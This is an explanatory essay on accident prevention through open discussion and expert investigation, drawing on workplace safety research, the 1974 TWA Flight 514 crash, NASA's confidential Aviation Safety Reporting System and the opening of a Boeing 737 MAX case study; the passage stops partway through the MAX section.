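# Preventing Accidents Through Open Discussion and Expert Scrutiny: Aviation, Workplaces and AI Development

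## The argument that openly examined failures can be prevented

Accident investigation aims to find out why something went wrong so that it does not happen again. Its best-known form is in commercial aviation, where specialists study the wreckage, the recordings and the crew's decisions after a crash, then make their conclusions public. Aviation experts from around the world wrote common rules for this work in 1951, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The rules rest on an idea that Kyra Dempsey describes in an essay excerpted by Longreads, that asking why a crash happened is often more useful than asking who caused it.

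The practice rests on the claim that people can prevent a failure from recurring if they discuss it openly and let experts examine it. Blay Whitby, an ethicist writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, warns that "a secret accident is likely to happen again". Whitby wants the computing industry to adopt aviation's approach, in which technical experts investigate without assigning blame and anyone can read the result. He considers this especially urgent for AI developers. A good deal of aviation history supports the claim, but it depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong even if the others hold.

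### Terms

Suppose a warehouse forbids forklift trucks to come within two metres of anyone on foot. If a truck passes a packer at a metre and a half, slowly and in full view, that is an *incident*, an unintended event that breaches a safety limit, whether or not it harms anyone. If a truck comes round a blind corner and stops centimetres from the packer, that is both an incident and a *near miss*, an event that could easily have become an accident but did not. If the truck fails to stop and crushes the packer's foot, that is an *accident*, an unintended event that causes serious harm.

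The manager says the driver was going too fast, which is true. But the company had moved the packing benches to that corner to make room for stock, and it pays its drivers by the pallet. A new driver would face the same corner and the same pay scheme. The *root cause* is the underlying condition that must change to prevent the failure from recurring, in this case the layout and the pay scheme. An *independent investigation* is an inquiry by people who answer neither to the organisation that failed nor to its regulator, so neither the company's safety officer nor the government inspector who approved the new layout could lead one.

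### The chain of premises

Suppose the company runs six more warehouses and its competitors run hundreds. For one packer's injury to spare somebody else the same, seven things have to hold:

1. Failures of this kind have causes that recur.
2. Somebody sees a warning.
3. That person reports it.
4. Competent outsiders find the root cause.
5. The finding reaches others who run the same risk.
6. Those others act on it.
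7. Somebody checks that they did.

Safety researchers use similar models. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle of reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up, in which a failure at any step affects the end result. If each of seven steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real steps are not independent, which can make matters worse, since a firm that punishes people for reporting problems is also unlikely to welcome outside investigators.

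Whether the causes of accidents recur depends partly on how deeply one looks. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) draws on his long career as a safety consultant to argue that many serious injuries are singular events, with few similar cases on record. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* (2023) argues the opposite, that most accidents closely resemble earlier ones. These views can be partly reconciled. Manuele quotes the psychologist James Reason on "latent conditions", such as poor design or unworkable procedures, which may exist in an organisation for years before they combine with local circumstances to cause an accident. The same condition can keep causing accidents even if the exact sequence of events never repeats.

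People also have to recognise a warning before they can act on it. American hospitals have unusually good data on this because government inspectors had already identified cases of harm from patient records. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the hospitals what they had done about each case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the answers covered 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, and the hospitals had not recorded 49% of the events in their own reporting or surveillance systems. In nearly half of those missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture grave events than temporary ones.

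People who recognise a warning may still keep quiet. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, held seven focus groups in industrial and construction firms and grouped the obstacles to learning into five categories: time, fear of negative consequences, people's beliefs, lack of competence and lack of urgency. Fear affects reporting most directly, and it is why aviation lets pilots report hazards to a body that protects their identity.

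In a passage Manuele quotes, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* complained that many inquiries find a technical fault, connect it to some version of operator error and stop. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person and believes the problem solved. Interviews with 22 Swedish investigators, reported in *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), suggest that this happens partly because many investigations went no further than causes for which a practical remedy was already at hand. *Accident investigation and learning effects within emergency organisations and across societal sectors* (2012), from the University of Stavanger, observes that no objective rule determines where an investigator should stop, and that investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen shape the causes they find. Identifying a "root cause"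 therefore always involves judgement. In the warehouse, one could go on to ask why the company pays by the pallet, and then why its customers demand such low prices. An investigation can usefully stop at a condition that somebody has the power to change, if changing it would prevent a repeat. Investigators of a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon reached such a point. According to Dempsey, they concluded that neither crew was at fault, because the pilots probably could not have seen each other in time, and that the cause was the absence of any positive means of preventing midair collisions.

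Even a sound finding may not reach other workplaces. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929), the American insurance engineer Heinrich described how a safety engineer would arrive at a steel mill or a bakery knowing nothing about what had caused accidents at others, and had to judge from that site alone. Circulating the information is only part of the solution, since the construction study found that it does not always change what people do.

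Learning from failures seems to be weakest after the investigation. Drupsteen-Sint divided learning from incidents into five phases and 13 steps, then used a survey and three case studies to find where organisations had difficulty. The bottlenecks were mainly in planning and evaluating improvements, so in many organisations most of what the analysis had produced went unused. Goode and colleagues noticed that investigation manuals give little guidance on how to get from a cause to a remedy, and that organisations tend to treat each cause in isolation, which can create new problems elsewhere. They ran workshops to help Australian providers of outdoor activities develop better remedies. The resulting plans spread responsibility well beyond the front-line instructor, but most did not account for how working practices drift and safeguards weaken over time. A participant in the research for *Understanding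 adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025) called the whole process "a bit more of a tick box exercise".

Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 harm events, and the inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of those. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to some change. If the 48 were typical, roughly 8% to 12% of all the harm events led to an improvement, depending on how one counts the cases where capture was unclear. Not every harm calls for a new procedure, and the hospitals often said that the harm was a known complication or that they had dealt with the cause at once. But some events went uninvestigated partly because hospitals believed they were unpreventable, when an investigation might have shown whether they were.

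Checking has problems too. HHS OIG recommended that the agency running Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, have its hospital surveyors prioritise an existing rule on quality improvement. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed unimplemented in November 2025. Checks can also reward the wrong thing. *Closing investigations* (2025) reports that rigid timelines in the English health system encouraged organisations to finish investigations at the expense of learning from them.

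### The strong reading and the weak one

People who say that accidents are preventable may mean that every accident can be prevented, or only that a failure need not recur once experts have examined it and published their findings. The weaker claim does not cover the first accident of its kind, and it holds only if the findings reach someone who then acts on them.

The strong reading was circulating in American industry a century ago. In 1926 the Secretary of Labor, James J. Davis, called state governors to a conference on industrial accidents and told them that experts considered "fully 85 per cent" of accidents preventable. President Coolidge was more careful. His letter to the conference, printed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proceedings of the Industrial Accident Prevention Conference* (1926), called for hope if those who made the claim were "even approximately right". Five years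 later Heinrich, the engineer who had complained about the missing statistics, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which gave the estimate that lasted longest, that 98% of accidents were preventable. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and classed the remaining 2% as unpreventable.

Later researchers criticized Heinrich's data. He had used about 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records, and nobody can now inspect them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a posthumous fifth edition, told Manuele that he and his colleague had only the earlier editions to work from. Insurance claims rarely recorded causes, and Manuele judged the causal information inadequate in roughly 80% of more than 1,700 incident reports written by supervisors and investigation teams. The safety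 consultant Judith Erickson, interviewed for Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, pointed out that some of the supervisors whose reports Heinrich relied on had a stake in blaming the worker.

Heinrich's method was worse than his sources. He attributed each accident to either a person or a machine, never both. When Pennsylvania officials allowed for both in a 1953 study of 91,773 cases, they found hazardous conditions in 92% of non-fatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93%. Manuele describes a death at a plant that produced a toxic gas with no colour or smell. The gas detection system was wearing out, and an internal auditor recommended replacing it, but management refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the enclosed area without the required gas test. The alarm failed, and an employee who entered without testing died. Heinrich's method could classify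 this death as a single unsafe act, which would hide the other causes.

A second Heinrich ratio seems to justify collecting reports of small mishaps. Heinrich wrote that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many practitioners concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion. Manuele found that the description of the 330 changed between editions, without explanation, from accidents with the same cause to accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". American insurance data are also evidence against proportional reductions, since compensation claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000 between 1999 and 2003. Near misses can still be informative. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a lot of energy is involved, as with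 powered vehicles. This would include the warehouse forklift, but a long record of cut fingers is a much poorer guide to the risk of an explosion.

Heinrich's defenders have a point about his views, though not about his numbers. *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch, 2019) found that a school of recent critics often attributed claims to Heinrich that a proper reading does not support. Blaming workers for most accidents was common at the time; a historical survey from TU Delft puts the usual share at 75–90%. Heinrich also held that management had the best opportunity to prevent accidents and should take responsibility for doing so. He had reservations about the strong reading, too. In the 1929 paper, he told an audience of insurance people that there would always be enough accidents to keep them in business. A 1943 text from Busch's collection, reproduced in SAFTENG's *Safety Thought of the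 Week…Defending Heinrich again*, says that at least 50% of accidents are "practically preventable", and that the figure reaches 98% only if one ignores money and other practical limits.

That qualification concedes most of the strong reading, because real organisations have to work within financial and practical limits. The 98% figure has a deeper problem because Heinrich sorted past accidents by cause and assumed that any cause he could name could be removed. Nobody had tested this by removing the causes and counting the accidents that followed. Some theorists go further and hold that certain complex systems will produce accidents whatever their operators learn. The weak reading does not depend on such a percentage and is compatible with that theory, so it is the version worth testing.

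### Who discusses, who examines, who hears

Open discussion and expert scrutiny can each exist without the other. Davis's programme for 1926 was nearly all discussion. It called for complete accident statistics, prompt publication and a safety museum, but did not mention inspectors. Davis thought industry needed only this kind of education, because an employer who knew the national toll would redouble his efforts. The gas plant had expert scrutiny without open discussion. A competent auditor examined the hazard and named the remedy, but only the people who would have had to pay for the remedy heard about it.

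The effects of openness also depend on the audience. Telling the *public* brings pressure and lets outsiders check the organisation's reasoning. Telling a *regulator* informs someone who can compel a change, though the regulator may keep the facts confidential or do nothing. Telling *peers*, others who run the same risk, is the most direct way to prevent accidents elsewhere, and it can be done without telling the public. Lindberg and Hansson write in *Accident prevention through experience feedback* that aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil all exchange accident reports across borders, while learning from accidents in homes, playgrounds and tourism is sporadic. An organisation may also disclose failures to one audience but not another. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals recorded, they were required to report 15 to federal or state authorities but reported five. They voluntarily reported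 another seven to outside groups for learning purposes.

The usual objection to wider openness is commercial secrecy. Whitby replies that airlines and aircraft makers also compete, yet accept that investigators may examine their products and staff and publish the findings. This shows that competition alone does not rule out openness, but not whether companies would accept such terms unless the law required it. Whitby also thinks it vital that prosecutors cannot build a case on the investigators' conclusions, because witnesses then talk freely.

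For any particular failure, the chain comes down to four questions:

- **Who knew?** Somebody may have seen the hazard before the accident, or the signs may have been there with nobody placed to read them.
- **Who was told?** A warning to a line manager, a regulator, a rival firm and the public are four different events.
- **Who examined it?** The examiners' competence matters, and so does the question of whom they answer to and how far past the last human error they looked.
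- **Who acted?** This includes whether anybody went back to check.

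## TWA Flight 514 and confidential reporting by pilots

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew and the air traffic controller had understood an instruction differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived, but United had warned only its own pilots. In *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced who had known of the danger. CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

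### The approach to Dulles

The Boeing 727 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there. The captain and TWA's dispatcher agreed to divert to Dulles, and the crew prepared for a non-precision approach to runway 12. In such an approach, radio beacons give pilots direction and distance but do not guide their descent, so the pilots have to read the safe altitudes off a printed chart. The crew went over their chart several times.

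About 80 nautical miles out, a controller put the flight on a course straight to the runway. At 11:04 the crew reported level at 7,000 feet. Five seconds later the Dulles approach controller cleared them for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The plane was still 44 nautical miles from the airport, with mountains in between.

"Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the first officer started down. The chart's side view showed a minimum altitude of 1,800 feet, but only for the last part of the approach, close to the airport. The map view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet between a beacon at Front Royal and a point called Round Hill, about 18 miles out, and marked the high ground to the west. Three minutes into the descent, the captain remarked that "according to this dumb sheet" the minimum was 3,400 feet as far as Round Hill. He then reasoned that a clearance allowed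 him to go straight down to the initial approach altitude.

The aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet in turbulence. An alarm that measures height above the ground sounded seven seconds before impact, too late for the crew to climb away. The controller saw on his display that the flight was at about 2,000 feet and called to ask its altitude, 32 seconds after it had hit Mount Weather.

Controllers and pilots both had reasons for their assumptions. Controllers were used to steering flights by radar, and often cleared them below the altitudes on the chart, using separate minimums that pilots could not see. Pilots expected that a controller would not clear them until they were safely past any obstacle. But witnesses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and employs the controllers, testified that Flight 514's crew was doing its own navigation and was responsible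 for staying clear of the ground. Their argument depended on whether the flight was a "radar arrival", a term the controllers' handbook did not define. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of another airliner had received a similar clearance for the same approach. He asked for the minimum altitude at his position, accepted radar guidance down to the runway and landed.

### Who had known

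The NTSB did not name the airline that had the earlier near miss, but NASA later identified it as United in *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an issue of its safety newsletter. United had started an internal reporting programme in January 1974. Pilots could report hazards anonymously, and the company promised not to punish them. In October a crew used the programme to report that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles from the beacon at Dulles, before reaching Round Hill. They had landed without incident and realised how low they had been only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. Their captain, like the captain of the TWA flight later, had believed that the clearance let him descend at once.

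United investigated and contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch flights on radar when other duties allowed. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It notified its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

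The notice addressed the same belief that led the TWA crew to descend, but TWA's pilots never received it. The understanding with the tower did not help either, since six weeks later Dulles cleared Flight 514 for its approach from 44 miles out. Even a clearance at 30 miles would have come before the mountain, which is 25 miles from the airport. Later accounts disagree about how much the FAA learned. According to NASA's newsletter, United notified the FAA. *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the FAA's review of the crash and its lessons, states that United kept the event inside the company but also contacted the tower. The accident report supports only a conversation with the tower, with no formal recommendation.

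The FAA had already heard about the hazard from others. In 1967 the US Air Force questioned who was responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of the ground during an instrument approach. The FAA changed its handbook but did not require an altitude limit with every clearance, and the two organisations were still exchanging letters ten days after the crash. On 1 July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA, calling the situation potentially disastrous and arguing that pilots, controllers and inspectors had to agree on what a pilot could safely do after a clearance that gave no altitude.

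The FAA answered that it was studying the problem. In December 1970 it sent controllers a notice urging care. A few weeks later the director of its air traffic service, William Flener, wrote an internal memo listing five altitudes that pilots might think they should keep to. Flener called the notice a "temporary fix" and asked colleagues for a permanent one. The FAA cancelled the notice in June 1971. At the public hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support their testimony.

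NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual account of what the crash revealed, which is that no system existed to pass critical information from one airline to the others. That is true of United's warning, but TWA itself had reported the hazard to the FAA in writing, and the FAA left it unresolved for four years. A better way of circulating reports could have warned TWA's pilots, but it would not by itself have made the FAA remove the hazard.

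Witnesses at the hearing testified that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a system that would give immunity to people who reported. The crash led to such a system, which collects confidential reports of near misses. It added to the public investigations of accidents that already existed.

### The public investigation

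Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. A 1974 law removed the Board from the department in April 1975, during the Flight 514 inquiry. The President nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The separation mattered to the inquiry because the FAA had written the handbook, designed the approach and employed the controller. The Board's list of contributing factors included the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, which the agency had known about for several years.

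The Board invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". In this case they included TWA, the FAA, Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the unions of the pilots and controllers. A manufacturer knows its aircraft better than anyone else, and the Board could not afford to keep that expertise on its own staff. But the parties may face lawsuits over the accident they are helping to explain. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, warned of this conflict of interest. The Board limits it by excluding lawyers and insurers from the party teams and by writing the analysis itself. It also admits critics, such as the Aviation Consumer Action Project, a passenger group that was a party to the four-week public hearing on Flight 514.

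The Board's members had the same evidence but split three to two on the probable cause. The majority found that it was the crew's decision to descend, which resulted from unclear air traffic procedures and a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers. Members McAdams and Haley dissented, saying that terminology had caused no difficulty. They thought that the flight was clearly a radar arrival, that the controller broke an existing rule by not giving an altitude, and that the pilot should have followed the chart or asked. The majority's finding suggests rewriting the procedures, while the dissent suggests enforcing the existing rule. The Board printed the dissent in the same report, with extracts from the testimony, so that readers could judge for themselves.

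The Board cannot order anyone to change. Instead, it issues *safety recommendations*, published proposals that the recipient may accept or refuse. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days but not to agree. The Board sent the FAA 14 recommendations after Flight 514. One concerned warnings to pilots who were flying too low, which the handbook had left to the controller's discretion. The FAA replied that it had now made such warnings a first-priority duty, alongside keeping aircraft apart. Another recommendation asked the FAA to move the monitor for a Dulles distance beacon into the Dulles control facility, so that controllers would know immediately if the beacon failed. The FAA agreed with the aim but kept the monitor where it was, and promised to look into a simple on-off indicator for its towers.

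Federal law also bars the Board's reports from civil lawsuits for damages. A widow suing an airline can use the factual records the Board's investigators gathered, but she cannot put the Board's view of the probable cause before a jury. The Board can therefore name a cause without deciding who pays damages. This protection is narrower than the one Whitby wants, because its wording covers civil claims and not prosecutions.

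Annex 13 sets similar rules for international aviation. It says the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, may each send a representative, so a government cannot examine its own airline or manufacturer entirely in private. The investigating country should publish a final report within 12 months if it can, though many reports never appear. The NTSB adopted its report on Flight 514 on 26 November 1975, five days short of a year after the crash. A government that receives a safety recommendation should say within 90 days what it will do. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains the annex, cannot enforce these rules, and a country that departs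 from a standard only has to notify the others.

### Reporting to NASA

*Confidential reporting*, in which people report hazards to a body that knows but protects their identity, is meant to find hazards before people die, rather than in an accident investigation afterwards. The FAA launched such a programme in the spring of 1975, before the Board had finished its report. At first it invited pilots to report to the FAA itself, so they would be confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon turned to NASA, which, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains, was a research organisation with no regulatory or enforcement authority. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, and NASA receives the reports.

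Pilots send most of the reports, but anyone may file one, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA takes names so that analysts can make these calls. The name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts then delete anything else that might identify the people involved, and they destroy the original report after coding it for the database.

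The reporter gets two separate protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the reporter. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar data, it may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate. This second promise is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a candid report will not be used to punish the person or company that made it, and it holds only if:

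- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The strip that NASA returns to the pilot is proof that the pilot filed a report. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. NASA passes on reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name included. A pilot who has damaged an aircraft and hurt a passenger therefore gains nothing by reporting it to NASA, so the system mainly collects reports of events that ended well.

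The waiver's requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" has caused problems for pilots. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a judge's finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. Shackelford called the decision a blow to the programme. A pilot deciding whether to file cannot be sure in advance whether a careless act will count as inadvertent. The system has a better record on confidentiality. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached it under NASA's management.

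When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty beacon or a confusing chart, ASRS sends a message to whoever can fix it. Urgent cases go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices, and NASA raises some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. In 2023, ASRS told Los Angeles airport that pilots were finding some taxiway markings confusing. The airport replied that the area met the standards but said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active taxiway. In another 2023 case, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and gave a date for correcting them.

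An ASRS briefing page put the annual response rate to its alerts and notices between 24% and 36% from 1999 to 2006, with higher rates among recipients other than manufacturers. A recipient may fix a problem without replying, so these figures understate the action taken, but NASA cannot require a recipient to reply or to act. NASA ASRS's *Program Outputs* states that the system acts "through, and with the cooperation of, others". The NTSB has the same limit, and ASRS would have had the same difficulty as the NTSB did with the FAA in 1970.

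ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began. In June 2026 it received 11,992, including 5,792 from airline and air taxi pilots and 432 from controllers, according to NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). It issued 35 alerts that month. Over fifty years it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful, because NASA prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter and puts a selection in a public database, where pilots from any airline can read them. If the system had existed in October 1974, the United crew's account could have gone to both the FAA and TWA's pilots.

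### What a count of reports measures

With so many reports on file, it is tempting to count them. If reports of runway confusion double, runways would seem to have become twice as dangerous. But the number of reports depends on two things, how often the event happens and how often the people involved choose to report it:

reports = events × share reported

Suppose an event happens 100 times in one year and 40% of the crews involved report it, then happens 200 times the next year and only 20% report it. Both years produce 40 reports, even though the event became twice as common. Nobody knows what share of events crews report, and that share changes whenever a form becomes easier to file, an airline encourages its staff to report, or a pilot worries about a penalty.

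The number of reports can be a misleading measure of safety, as the history of ASRS shows. Monthly reports have grown thirtyfold since the 1970s, while flying has become far safer. In 2020 the annual total fell 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA ASRS (2021) attributed to fewer flights during the pandemic. Reports also declined during 2025 in a smaller programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), an American industry body. The foundation considered the season, better training and safer flying as explanations, but cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation more likely, since ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

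Other distortions enter after a report arrives. Several people may report the same event, so ASRS analysts merge their accounts. NASA does not verify what reporters tell it. The public database holds only some of the reports, and they are not a random sample. Linda Connell, who ran ASRS at the time, told Flight Safety Foundation that her staff tried to select "the top layer of the pool" and lacked the money to process more. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in the online aviation encyclopedia SKYbrary, cautions that people have often treated the data as statistically valid when they are not.

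A genuine report proves that something can happen, and a thousand reports of separate events prove that it happened at least a thousand times. Narratives can also show how it happened, which a radar track cannot. ACSF (2026) reviewed its own reports for 2026 and judged them well suited to showing where risk was concentrated, but not to measuring how much it had changed. To measure change, airlines need data that do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. James Higgins, an aviation researcher at the University of North Dakota, writes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that analysts now read flight data recorders after ordinary flights as well as after crashes, and can see whether approaches to a particular runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned.

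### Whether airlines learn

The best evidence that flying has become safer is the fall in deaths. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has tracked the risk to airline passengers for decades. He prefers to measure it per boarding, because most of the danger is in takeoff and landing and a long flight is hardly riskier than a short one. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is a roughly 39-fold improvement, or a halving of the risk about every ten years. In October 2024, Higgins put the risk of dying for a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

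Countries differ widely from the average. In Barnett and Reig Torra's most dangerous group of countries, passengers died at more than thirty times the rate of those in the safest. Differences in money, training and the quality of regulators probably explain the gap. Access to accident reports cannot explain it, because airlines in both groups can read the same ones, and they often fly the same models of aircraft. Improvement has also been uneven from year to year. *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge*, by Sean Broderick, reports from industry figures that the worldwide accident rate fell in 2025 but the rate of fatal accidents rose. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, declined slightly in the United States that year, but the most severe ones increased by 44% (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

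A long fall in deaths does not show that openness caused it, and the most obvious alternative explanation is better equipment. After Flight 514, the FAA required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is rising towards the aircraft too fast. The FAA credits the system and its successor with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. In *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of the crash, Hassan Shahidi, president of Flight Safety Foundation, calls such systems a key contributor to the decline in fatal accidents.

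Yet the equipment that saved passengers is hard to separate from the investigations that showed regulators where older technology fell short. Donald Bateman, an engineer, had invented the warning system in response to crashes of this kind, and the Flight 514 inquiry helped make it compulsory. The early version detected only the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines crew flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with a working system on board, and only four of the 163 people survived. That accident prompted regulators to require a newer design, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the terrain.

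Training may also have reduced accidents. In an article based on their book *Meltdown*, Clearfield and Tilcsik give much of the credit to a programme from the late 1970s that taught first officers to challenge a captain's decisions and captains to listen. They also credit cockpit controls that let each pilot see what the other is doing, and near-miss reporting. One crew reported to ASRS that a late change of runway had forced them into too steep a descent, and the FAA changed the procedure. NASA says that ASRS reports were also key to developing the crew training. It calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

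Some researchers have tried to get round this by comparing airlines. If learning from failure matters, an airline's record should improve more after particular kinds of failure than general trends in equipment and training would predict. *Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, used the accidents and incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 to examine whether an airline learns more from a run of failures with the same cause or from failures with varied causes. It measured learning as a later reduction in the airline's accident and incident rates, allowing for other influences.

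Airlines learned more from failures with varied causes than from failures with similar ones. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that repeated similar failures invite a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, while varied ones force people to look deeper. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. The result supports circulating findings widely, at least for generalists, but it also implies that a published report will help some airlines more than others.

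Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked at near misses in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), with US data from 1990 to 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. In outline, it models each airline's expected number of accidents as

log(expected accidents) = the airline's own constant + effects of past accidents and near misses + other factors

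The constant accounts for permanent differences between airlines, such as their routes or management, so each airline is compared with itself at different times. A negative effect means accidents became rarer after that kind of experience.

Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Neither study was an experiment, so what looks like learning may partly be chance, because an airline tends to do better after an unusually bad spell even if it has learned nothing. Chance doesn't explain as well why airlines improved after obviously dangerous near misses but not after the others.

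In United's 1974 near miss, the crew landed normally and realized only later that they had been at 1,800 feet on the wrong side of Round Hill. United responded, but after its other pilots read the chart correctly, it concluded that the procedure needed no change. An investigator who asked why a trained crew had misread the clearance might have found the Air Force's letters, TWA's letter and Flener's list of five altitudes.

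## The Boeing 737 MAX and a hazard kept from pilots

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew survived a hazard without knowing what had caused it, as the United crew had in 1974. Their Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had been carrying passengers for 17 months, kept pushing its own nose down on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the other two to use the switches that cut electric power to the moving part of the tail, and they landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain listed the warning messages but left out the nose-down movements and the switches that had stopped them. The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft without that information, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

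On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that most MAX pilots had never heard of before the first crash.

### What the software did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus, updating a design first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft flew. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models. The MAX's nose tended to pitch up when the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable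 wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Each push lasted up to 10 seconds. Pilots could reverse it with their electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to cut the power to the stabiliser. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

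Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then strengthened it for low speeds, where it had to move the stabiliser further. Two senior managers, including chief project engineer Michael Teal, approved the stronger version in March 2016, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Teal later told congressional investigators that he had relied on the programme's engineers and had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites his interview in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

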